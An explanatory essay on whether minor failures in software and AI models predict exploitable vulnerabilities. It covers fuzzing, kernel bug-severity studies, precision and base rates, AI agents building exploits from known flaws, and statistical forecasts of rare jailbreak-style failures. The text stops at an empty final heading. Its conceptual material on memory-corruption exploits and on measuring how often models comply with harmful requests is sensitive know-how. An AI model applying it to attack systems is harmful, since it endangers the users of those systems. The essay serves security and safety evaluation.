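# Do small failures in AI models predict exploitable ones?

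## Small failures, vulnerabilities and what it means to predict

In software security, a small failure such as a crash is sometimes the first visible sign of a flaw that an attacker can use. Testers therefore feed programs odd inputs, collect the crashes and check whether each one comes from such a flaw. AI models also fail in small ways, such as breaking a requested format, overusing a strange word, refusing a harmless request or answering one they should have declined. These failures deserve more attention if they predict serious ones, in which someone gets a model to do what its developers meant to prevent.

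The software method began one night in 1988, when Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. The storm added stray characters to what he typed, and they crashed programs on the UNIX system at the other end. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) then fed random characters to 88 standard programs and made between 24% and 33% of them crash or hang, depending on the version of UNIX. The programming practice behind one of the bugs had also created one of the openings used by the Internet worm, a self-spreading program that disrupted networked computers in 1988.

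After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal had favoured metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of "goblin", and the habit then spread to answers given without it. Although the oddity had a traceable cause, OpenAI describes no way for an attacker to exploit it.

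### The terms

An anomaly is a small departure from intended behaviour that does little or no harm by itself. The goblins were an anomaly, as was each crash on Miller's telephone line. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make a system do what it is meant to prevent, and an exploit is a working use of a vulnerability. In its online glossary, NIST, the US standards institute, also counts weak procedures and controls around a system as vulnerabilities. This matters for AI because the weak point may be in the software around a model rather than in the model itself.

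*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a missing length check. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault produces when something triggers it. A failure occurs when the error makes the system deliver the wrong service. A fault can lie dormant for years, and many errors never become visible. In these terms, an anomaly is a minor failure, and the practical question is what else its fault can cause.

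Some terms apply only to language models. A refusal failure occurs when a model answers a request its developers trained it to decline, or declines one it should answer. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. NIST (2025) calls this indirect prompt injection, and also counts attacks that the user types in directly as prompt injection.

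Fuzzing, which developed from Miller's experiment, means testing a system with large numbers of generated or altered inputs and watching for failures. Even its simplest version still works. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, repeated the test three decades later and crashed or hung 9 of 74 utilities on Linux and 12 of 76 on macOS. Every fuzzer needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether an output counts as a failure. The classic rule is that a program fails if it crashes or hangs. This rule is so lenient that a compiler that printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin would pass, as the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) points out. It is still useful because a crash often means that the program has accessed memory it should not have. Language models have no failure rule that is as easy to apply.

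Triage means deciding which reported failures to investigate, how urgently, and which to close. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists "validation and prioritization" as the phase that follows a report. Its guidance on severity separates critical flaws that need immediate action from rare ones that are hard to exploit. Triage of anomalies has to start a step earlier, because nobody yet knows whether there is a vulnerability to rank.

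### Why the same query fails only sometimes

A conventional program usually gives the same output for the same input, so a tester who finds a crash can reproduce it. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is chosen partly by chance. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Each token affects the probabilities of those that follow, so an early draw can determine the whole answer. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time and complies 5% of the time. A single test will most likely make the model look safe, but someone who asks twenty times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one compliant answer.

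That 5% is the query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows a specified unwanted behaviour. This probability depends on a setting called temperature. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more probable, while at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, which in principle removes the randomness.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much this matters for refusals. Larsen gave four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) 876 harmful requests from two public test sets. Each model answered every request twenty times, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the sequence of random draws). Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once across the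 twenty answers. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the verdict from many samples only 92.5% of the time.

These figures should be discounted somewhat, because a change from refusal to partial answer counts as much as a change to full compliance, and larger models may be steadier. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of labels changed, which Larsen attributes partly to rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic and partly to inconsistent labelling. Still, a refusal failure that appears once and then vanishes may be a real behaviour with a low probability, so its disappearance doesn't prove that the report was mistaken.

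### Three things that "predict" can mean

People who say that small failures predict serious ones may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

Shared cause is the claim that an anomaly and an exploit come from the same flaw. Miller's study contains a clear example, though it involves a crash and a hang rather than an attack. A random input crashed a UNIX command interpreter called csh. The team traced the crash to a routine that treated part of an error message as formatting instructions, then wrote a second input by hand that triggered the same fault and hung most versions of the program. The Internet worm is a looser case, because the crash and the attack had a programming practice in common but not necessarily the same line of code.

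To support the claim that an anomaly and an exploit share a cause, an investigator has to trace both to the same flaw and, ideally, repair it and confirm that both disappear. If the exploit still works after the anomaly is gone, they were separate problems. This test is harder to interpret for a language model because the repair may mean retraining, which changes many things at once. Finding the cause of the anomaly does not by itself connect it to an exploit. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins without finding an exploit linked to it.

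Shared location is the weaker, more statistical claim that systems or components with more anomalies also have more vulnerabilities, whether or not any particular anomaly leads to a vulnerability. For example, a careless team might leave both kinds of flaw in the same module. The claim would be supported if components with more anomalies in one period had more vulnerabilities in the next, after adjusting for size, amount of use and how hard people looked. Without that adjustment, the correlation is close to worthless, because a component ten times as large will tend to have more of both.

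With models, "location" could mean a model version, a language or a subject. Anomalies cluster by subject. When Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, 89% of those about copyrighted material got unstable answers, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen's explanation is that training sets a clear rule for self-harm and an ambiguous one for copyright. If so, the cluster reflects the ambiguous rule and is not a good reason for an attacker to expect the worst vulnerabilities there.

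Shared distribution, the most ambitious of the claims, is that one can calculate the rate of rare failures from the rate of common ones. Safety engineers in other industries have long wanted to do this because they see too few accidents to estimate the accident rate directly. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes how nuclear and other industries use precursors, which are smaller events that can lead to an accident. Analysts estimate how often a precursor occurs and multiply by the probability that it turns into an accident. As a hypothetical example, if a plant has 20 precursors a year and one in a thousand becomes an accident, the plant should expect 0.02 accidents a year, or one every fifty years.

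The hard part is estimating the one-in-a-thousand figure. Analysts get it from a model of how the plant works, with its parts and backup systems laid out in order. Nobody has a comparable diagram of a language model. Researchers could support the claim for AI by estimating the rate of a rare failure from common ones, publishing the number, and then running enough queries to see whether it was right. Such a forecast can succeed without anyone learning which flaw is responsible, so it is useful for deciding whether to release a model but of little help in repairing one.

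### Base rates, precision and recall

Even if one of these links is real, it may be too weak to act on. The reason is arithmetic, as the following invented example illustrates.

Suppose a developer logs 10,000 anomalies, and 100 of them reflect an exploitable flaw, a base rate of 1%. A triage rule flags 80 of those 100, so its recall, the share of real problems it flags, is 80%. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which adds 495 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is therefore 80 out of 575, or about 14%.

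The rule is not useless. A flagged anomaly is about fourteen times as likely as an average one to reflect an exploitable flaw, and among the 9,425 unflagged anomalies only 20 do, or about one in 470. But six alarms in seven lead nowhere. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of harmless anomalies that the rule flags, the general formula is:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

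Holding the rule fixed and changing only the base rate gives very different results.

| Base rate | Exploitable flaws in 10,000 anomalies | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

Security researchers know the problem from intrusion detection, the search for attackers in network traffic. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that when intrusions are rare, a detector needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. In the invented example, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 5% to about 0.8% of harmless anomalies for half the alarms to be correct.

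The bottom row of the table shows how a test can make a rule look better than it is. Researchers often build a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, because rare events are hard to collect. The invented rule's precision is 94% on such a set but 14% on the real mixture. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall for rare events, but warns that both mislead if sampling has inflated the share of positives. Plain accuracy is a worse measure, because the invented rule classifies about 95% of anomalies correctly, while a rule that never raised an alarm would classify 99% correctly.

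Lead time, the interval between the alarm and the harm in which someone can act, also matters. False alarms use it up. If the developer's staff can investigate five alarms a working day, the 575 alarms will occupy them for 115 working days, and an attacker may exploit a flaw near the end of the queue before they reach it. Bagian (2004), in *The Opportunity of Precursors*, describes a similar limit in the patient-safety programme of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Staff found enough problems to issue a hundred alerts a day but sent out only three or four a month, because hospitals would have started to ignore them if there were too many. Whether 14% precision is good enough therefore depends on how much effort an investigation takes and how much harm a missed flaw could do. It may be enough when the check is quick and the potential harm is grave.

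### Why disasters make prediction look easy

After a disaster, investigators nearly always find warnings. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses the two lost space shuttles. The O-rings, the seals whose failure destroyed Challenger in 1986, had partly failed before. Managers had seen debris strike the shuttle on many missions before a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged Columbia. Once the outcome is known, it is hard to understand how anyone missed the signs.

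Part of this is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as having been likely, or even inevitable, once it has happened. A doubt that came true stands out afterwards, but Bagian points out that people voice doubts at the last minute in any large project, and a manager has to decide which ones the data support.

Selection bias is a separate problem that would mislead even a fair-minded investigator. Starting from known disasters and looking back for precursors shows what share of disasters had a warning, but someone deciding whether to act on a warning needs to know what share of warnings end in disaster. In the invented example, a historian who studied only the 100 exploitable flaws would find that 80 had raised an alarm beforehand. The historian might call the rule an excellent predictor because the study would leave out the 495 false alarms. Studies that start from disasters also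 leave out shuttle missions that returned safely with debris damage and odd model outputs that nobody connected to an exploit.

A fair test requires researchers to fix the rule for flagging anomalies in advance, log every anomaly as it appears, including the dull ones, and later count how many of the flagged and unflagged ones reflected a real flaw. The log can still mislead if it depends on what people choose to report. Bagian describes a single report of a patient pinned to an MRI scanner by "sandbags" filled with magnetic particles. Going by the number of reports, the hazard was negligible, but staff visited hospitals anyway and found that metal objects flew into scanners quite often.

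## Do crashes and ordinary bugs predict exploits in software?

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers and all Android phones, comes close to having such a log. Since 2017, a public service called syzbot has continuously fuzzed the kernel and publicly posted the bugs it finds. *SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that syzbot had posted more than 4,000 bugs by June 2021. On average, a new bug appeared less than ten hours after the last, and developers took 51 days to fix one. Developers therefore have to choose which bugs to fix first, and the natural way to choose is by how bad each failure looks.

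That guide failed badly in at least one case, which Zou and colleagues describe. Kernel developers fixed a bug within 52 days of syzbot reporting it, but nobody realised that it could give an attacker full control of most Android devices, so the fix took over a year to reach Android's version of the kernel. Google recognised how serious the bug was only after someone caught attackers using it. A case picked because it ended badly proves little about the other 4,000, but some of them may also have been worse than they looked.

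### From bad input to attacker control

A program stores its data in memory, which works like a long row of numbered cells. Suppose a programmer sets aside 64 cells for a user's name and forgets to check the length of what the user types. The program can then crash in three steps, and a fourth step turns the crash into an exploit.

1. Someone enters 200 characters.
2. The program writes the extra 136 characters into the neighbouring cells, over whatever was there.
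3. Later the program uses one of those cells, perhaps to look up where its next instruction is. Random characters make a meaningless location, so the operating system stops the program. The user sees a crash.
4. An attacker who can choose the characters may be able to replace the meaningless location with a useful one. The program then keeps running, but it does what the attacker wants.

Here the crash and the exploit have the same cause, the missing length check, and adding the check prevents both. Other memory faults can likewise cause both crashes and exploits. In an out-of-bounds read, the program reads past the memory it should use. In a use-after-free, the program frees a block of memory and then keeps using it, although the block may by then hold other data.

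Most crashes don't let an attacker take control of the program. Many programs contain checks that halt them when something is wrong, and some faults send the program to an empty address where an attacker can do nothing. An attacker could still use such a bug to knock a service offline, but not to take it over. Operating systems also randomize the layout of memory, so an attacker who can overwrite a location may not know what to write there. A memory crash is therefore good evidence of a fault, but much weaker evidence that anyone could control what the fault does.

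### Why the first symptom can mislead

A fuzzer normally stops the program at the first error, because its operators want to find and fix bugs, and once memory is corrupt, the program's later behaviour reveals little about the original mistake. Zou and colleagues point out that stopping there is wrong for judging severity, because the worst effect may come later. syzbot also titles each report automatically from the first symptom, so a developer skimming the list sees "out-of-bounds read" even when the same bug could do far more damage.

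In their main example, the kernel read past the end of an array, picked up a junk address and crashed. With a valid address in the same place, it would have kept running, and an attacker could have altered memory and then chosen which code the kernel ran. Developers fixed the bug without noticing that it could be exploited this way. The fix took them almost four months, and the bug never received a CVE number, which would have identified it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

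The same fault can also do different damage when the program reaches it by another route. In a second example, the recorded failure was a read from memory that the kernel had already released. A different request to the kernel would have used the same memory to decide what code to run, but syzbot's saved test never made that request. GREBE, another research tool, searches for such routes. In tests on 60 kernel bugs, it triggered kinds of error that were not in the original reports.

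### How many mild-looking kernel bugs are dangerous

SyzScope is a tool that searches for these hidden effects. It sorts bugs by what they let someone do to memory. A bug is high-risk if it does at least one of the following:

- writes to memory that the kernel should not change;
- takes the location of code to run from memory that the kernel has released or should not be reading;
- releases memory that it should not, or releases the same memory twice.

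Everything else is low-risk, including bugs that only read the wrong memory, failed internal checks and general crashes.

Zou and colleagues collected 1,170 bugs whose reports showed only low-risk effects. They excluded fixed bugs that another report had already shown to be high-risk. For each remaining bug, they ran the saved test that triggered it and let the kernel continue past the first error. They then tried variations of the test, searched the code for dangerous operations further along, and used symbolic execution to check whether the kernel could reach them. Symbolic execution treats the data an attacker might control as unknowns and works out whether any values would lead to a given point in the program. They analyzed each bug for at most eight hours on one processor core.

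Of the 1,170 bugs, 183 (15.6%) turned out to have high-risk effects. In 173 of them, the kernel could write to memory it should not, and in 42, an attacker might be able to change which code the kernel ran. The team wrote working demonstrations for three. They did not claim that all 183 were exploitable, because an attacker would still have to get past the kernel's other defences.

The true share of mild-looking bugs with high-risk effects is probably higher than 15.6%. The team found such effects in 18.4% of the bugs that developers had already fixed, but in 11.3% of those still open. It did not vary the test for open bugs because, without a fix for comparison, it could not confirm that a new effect came from the same bug. Much of the gap may therefore come from the less thorough search of open bugs.

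A bug's first symptom still helped predict whether it was high-risk. Of the 287 bugs that began as a bad memory read, 137 (48%) were high-risk, compared with 46 (5%) of the 883 that began as warnings, failed checks or general crashes. A triage rule that flagged every bad read and nothing else would have had 48% precision and 75% recall. That is far better than the invented rule in the previous section, partly because the base rate is so much higher. But the 46 high-risk bugs this rule missed would have been scattered among hundreds of harmless ones.

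Developers already fix bugs faster when the visible symptoms look more serious. On syzbot, use-after-free bugs took an average of 37 days to fix if they wrote to memory and 63 if they only read it. Out-of-bounds bugs took 29 and 89 days, respectively. Fixes also reached Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, sooner when the original report showed an out-of-bounds write (59 days) than when it showed only a warning (83 days). A dangerous bug whose first symptom is mild is therefore likely to wait as long for a fix as a mild bug.

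### From the test kernel to real systems

Very few of these bugs have become known real-world exploits, even though many seem dangerous. *SyzBridge* (Zou, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reported that syzbot had published over 5,000 bugs, of which only about five, or roughly one in a thousand, had become known real-world exploits.

This is partly because syzbot tests the development version of the kernel, which few people run. Most use a distribution, a packaged version of Linux such as Ubuntu, Fedora, Debian or SUSE. SyzBridge ran the saved tests for 230 bugs on 43 distribution releases. On average, 19.1% of the bugs appeared with administrator rights, and only 0.9% appeared with an ordinary user's rights. The second figure matters more for security, because someone with administrator rights usually controls the machine already.

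Many of the tests failed for reasons largely unrelated to the bug. Some relied on a debugging feature that ordinary kernels lack, and others needed a component that the distribution had not loaded. After the team adapted the tests automatically, the number of successes with administrator rights rose by 61%, and the total for ordinary users across the four distributions rose from 8 to 112. Even on Fedora, where ordinary users could trigger the most bugs, they could trigger only 46 of the 230.

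The team then combined SyzBridge with SyzScope and tried 282 high-risk bugs on 68 releases. It judged 53 of the bugs, or 19%, likely to be exploitable on at least one distribution. That is about ten times the number of known exploits, so the one-in-a-thousand figure greatly understates how many bugs someone could have used. That figure counts only public exploits, and most of the bugs may never have attracted anyone with the skill and time to try. But four in five high-risk bugs did not pass this more realistic test, so a dangerous effect in the laboratory is a reason to investigate further but should not be treated as an exploit.

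### Do buggy files become vulnerable files?

SyzScope and SyzBridge test whether a particular bug is exploitable. A separate claim is that code with many ordinary bugs also tends to have vulnerabilities. *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?*, a 2015 conference paper by Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, examined this claim in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, using 374,686 bug tracker entries and 703 vulnerabilities over six years.

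They chose five releases about a year apart, from January 2010 to February 2014. For every source file in a release, they counted the bugs reported in the year before the release that had led to a change in the file. Then they checked whether developers changed the file to fix a vulnerability reported in the year after the release. This avoids the hindsight problem because the bugs come first and the data include files that had bugs but never a vulnerability, although the researchers dropped files with no recorded bugs or vulnerabilities.

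Vulnerable files had more earlier bugs than other files in all five releases. The difference was statistically significant each time, but modest. Cohen's d is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual values spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Here it was 0.74 in the first release, 0.57 in the second, and between 0.29 and 0.39 in the last three. At 0.29, the bug counts of vulnerable and other files overlap by 89%. Many buggy files never had a known vulnerability, and many vulnerable files had few bugs.

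Even this modest gap partly reflects file size, since vulnerable files were also longer. To separate the effect of bugs from that of size, the study used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. The baseline model predicted vulnerability from the number of lines of code alone. The study then added one group of bugs at a time, fitted each model on one release and tested it on the next. The table gives the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen vulnerable file above a randomly chosen file without a vulnerability, where 50% is no better than guessing.

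| Release predicted | Size alone | Size and all bugs | Size and stability bugs | Size and new features | Size and security bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (2011) | 70.9% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 72.0% | 70.4% |
| 19 (2012) | 66.8% | 66.1% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 67.1% |
| 27 (2013) | 66.5% | 66.6% | 66.4% | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| 35 (2014) | 66.5% | 66.5% | 65.9% | 67.3% | 75.3% |

Adding a count of all earlier bugs to file length barely improved the predictions, and for one release it made them clearly worse. The stability group is the closest match to the crashes that fuzzers look for. It combines crashes, compatibility problems and regressions, which are features that used to work and then broke. It never improved on file length alone. Failures in building and testing the program helped by two percentage points at most.

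Earlier security bugs were better predictors, especially in the last two releases. But they are less interesting as predictors because they are already known to concern security, and there is some overlap between them and the vulnerabilities they were meant to predict. Work on new features helped in three of the four tests, perhaps because people have had less time to find flaws in new code.

Only 1.2% of the files in the last release were vulnerable, which limited how well even the best model could do. The model that used security bugs as a predictor found about half of the vulnerable files, but only 6% of the files it flagged were vulnerable. A model that used the count of all bugs instead found a similar share of the vulnerable files, but only 3% of the files it flagged were vulnerable.

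The paper also considers a hypothetical security review with time for only 20 files. If the reviewers picked the files with the most bugs per line, they would cover at most 1.4% of the vulnerabilities. A perfect choice of 20 files would cover 12% on average. In each of the five releases, none of the 20 files with the most vulnerabilities per line was among the 20 with the most bugs per line.

In an extended version of the study, Camilo and colleagues (2016) tested whether bugs predict the vulnerabilities that matter most, using official severity scores and the rewards that Google paid to people who reported flaws. The number of bugs in a file was not strongly linked to even the most severe vulnerabilities. The study covers one project with unusually well-funded security, and it would count an undiscovered vulnerability as absent. It is still close to the fair test described in the previous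 section.

### How both results can be true

The kernel and Chromium findings can both be true because SyzScope tests whether mild crashes and dangerous flaws share a cause, while the Chromium study tests whether ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities occur in the same files. A mild crash can come from a dangerous flaw even if it doesn't help predict whether the rest of the file contains others.

The Chromium study's design would miss most cases of the kind that SyzScope finds. Suppose a crash reported in March comes from an exploitable flaw, and a developer fixes it in April as an ordinary bug. The study would count one bug and no later vulnerability, because the fix removed both the crash and the vulnerability. The faster developers fix crashes, the less evidence such a study can provide of any cause that crashes and vulnerabilities share.

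The starting material also differs. SyzScope began with failures that a fuzzer had found in a kernel written in C, which leaves memory checks largely to the programmer. Chromium's tracker holds all kinds of reports, including feature requests and routine tasks. A bad memory read has an obvious route to attacker control, but a bug like a badly drawn button does not.

Someone doing triage should investigate individual suspicious failures and be sceptical of plans that rank whole components by their number of failures.

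### Treating every bug as a security bug

In 2024 the Linux kernel's developers took over assigning CVE numbers to flaws in the kernel, and they assign them very freely. They reason that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, because the kernel sits beneath everything else on the machine, and that the danger is often not apparent when someone fixes the bug.

The SyzScope results support this reasoning. Most bugs on syzbot had no CVE number, and Zou and colleagues found that having one could make a large practical difference. When one of their high-risk bugs received a CVE number in 2021, Ubuntu, Fedora, Red Hat and Debian all acted immediately. The team had requested CVE numbers for 32 bugs and had received eight when the paper was written.

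People who have to deal with the resulting volume of reports have complained about the policy. It accepts low precision in exchange for high recall. If every bug gets a number, a numbered bug is no more likely to be exploitable than the average bug, and the distributions lose the signal that made them act so fast in 2021. The policy moves triage from the kernel's developers to everyone who uses the kernel.

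That work has since grown. TechSpot (2026) reports that the kernel had around 500 numbered vulnerabilities per release for several years, until the figure rose to nearly 2,000 in 2026, and attributes the increase to bugs found by AI systems.

### What changes when AI can write the exploit

For most of the time syzbot has been running, turning a bug into an exploit took an expert days or weeks, so a minor bug was fairly safe because nobody would bother. AI has made this much easier. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested five AI agents on 40 known flaws for which software projects had paid rewards. Each agent exploited between 32.5% and 67.5% of them.

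*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) is larger and harder, with 898 known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. An AI agent received a description of each flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to develop the input into an exploit that ran code without permission. Another AI agent then checked that the exploit used the given flaw.

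With standard defences switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 120 (13%). An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 15. Anthropic had put that model's success rate at developing exploits without human help near zero. The researchers then repeated the successful attempts with randomised memory and similar defences switched on. The defences stopped most of the exploits, but Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 cases (5% of the full set) and GPT-5.5 in 21 (2%).

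In V8, agents were better at exploiting flaws that people had reported than flaws a fuzzer had found. Wang and colleagues suggest that people tend to report bugs with a clear security effect, while many fuzzer crashes are shallow. But one V8 bug became an exploit even though its visible effects would have given developers little reason to fix it quickly. It crashed only a debug build, a version with extra internal checks for developers, and produced a harmless error message in the normal version. GPT-5.4 turned it into a working exploit with the defences off, but failed with them on.

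Later systems have gone much further. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a run in which AI agents searched the Linux kernel for flaws, tested them and drafted repairs. Leong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* that the agents reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and produced working exploits for 948 (55%). Each exploit would let an ordinary user of a machine become its administrator. The run used an unreleased model specialised in security and cost roughly $1,280 per vulnerability, according to Kovacs (2026) in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*.

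The 55% isn't directly comparable to SyzScope's 15.6%. OpenAI's agents chose promising parts of the code and looked for suspicious logic there, so they started with a richer set of bugs than a fuzzer would find. They also worked from the code rather than from crashes. But one run produced 948 exploits, while only about five are known from syzbot's entire history. The syzbot count was probably low because few people had tried to exploit the bugs, not because the bugs were safe.

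Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before users receive the update that contains it, and attackers can use the fix to find the bug. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Shipping a published fix is therefore more urgent than it used to be.

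Attackers have been slower to exploit the bugs AI finds than these numbers might suggest. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July 2026 that attackers had used only about 1% of the vulnerabilities AI had found, citing research by the security company VulnCheck. Far more bugs could be exploited than actually are, and AI has so far changed the number that could be exploited much more than the number that are.

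Exploit-writing is cheap enough that defenders can try to exploit bugs instead of predicting which ones are exploitable. In the *ExploitGym* tests, an attempt by GPT-5.5 cost about $35 on average, so one attempt on each of syzbot's 5,000 bugs would cost around $175,000, which a large company could afford. A successful attempt shows that the flaw is exploitable on the system tested, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it isn't. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. No single model exploited more than 157 flaws in the two-hour tests, but all the runs together, including some that lasted six hours, exploited 239. A developer who relied only on the best model's two-hour attempts would have missed at least 82 flaws that other runs exploited.

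## When common small failures imply rare serious ones: the statistics

Kernel developers can rerun a suspicious crash to see what else the bug does, but language model developers often have no failure to rerun, because the worst ones may be too rare to turn up in testing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a chat model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would have about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred.

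If a model handles n random prompts without failing, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a hundred million would therefore take about 300 million prompts without a failure. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) consider plain sampling prohibitively expensive for precisely estimating even a rate of one in 100,000.

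Some researchers therefore try to calculate the rate of rare failures from the rate of more common ones, assuming that both come from the same distribution. This can work, but only under conditions that an attacker has a strong incentive to violate.

### Noisy images and nearby errors

An early result of this kind concerns image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Random noise, which looks like the grain in a dark photograph, makes them mislabel some pictures. An attacker can also make them fail with a tiny, carefully chosen change, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued that the two problems have the same source.

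Their argument is geometric. An image is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label. Suppose that a correctly labelled image lies at distance d from a flat boundary, with errors on the other side. Random noise of size σ shifts each number by a random amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the shift that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part also has standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the chance that it exceeds d, which gives:

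d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An error rate of 1% gives about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the typical length of the noise is σ times the square root of 150,528, or about 39. A classifier that mislabels 1% of these noisy copies therefore has an error about 170 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy. Cutting the error rate to one in a million would only double the distance to the nearest error, to 0.48.

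Real classifiers have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several neural networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then searched for the nearest error. Most of the distances they found were close to the formula's predictions. In one example, a network mislabeled 0.1% of a picture's noisy copies as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted from the poodle errors.

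None of the failed published defences against adversarial examples that Ford and colleagues examined had reduced errors in noise, so a quick test with random noise would have given reason to doubt them. But the link does not always hold. One classifier of handwritten digits had learned to resist small deliberate changes without getting any better at handling noise.

The formula does not apply to language models. A word cannot move 0.23 of the way towards another word, and researchers have no agreed measure of the distance between two prompts. The formula also relates errors of the same kind, wrong labels caused by random noise and wrong labels caused by an attacker, so it cannot be used to infer severe failures from mild ones, such as a broken format.

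### Scoring how close a query comes to failure

For language models, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) replaced distance with elicitation probability. If a model answers one harmful request once in 10,000 tries and another once in a million, the first has an elicitation probability a hundred times higher. "Small" here means unlikely rather than mild, because the answer would be just as harmful in either case.

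The forecast takes four steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all queries that would score higher, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n would exceed. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

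Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Just as averages of many random quantities tend towards a bell curve, the maxima of large samples tend, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three families of curves. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of scores above a given level falls in a nearly straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores behave this way, partly by analogy with how regularly models improve with more training. This is a reasonable guess that still needs testing for language models.

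In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries, so the ten highest scores run from roughly the one-in-100 query to the one-in-1,000 query. The fitted line gives an elicitation probability of one in a million for the one-in-100 query and one in 10,000 for the one-in-1,000 query. With natural logarithms, the scores are −2.63 and −2.22, the slope a is −5.68 and b is −19.52. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so the forecast score is −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68), or −1.41, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

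| Number of queries | Score | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.22% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The developer would probably see no failures when sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries. But among a million queries, the worst is forecast to produce a failure about once in fifteen tries.

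The forecast depends heavily on the slope of the line, which is estimated from only ten scores. If the one-in-100 query had a probability of one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, and the top query stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.28%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

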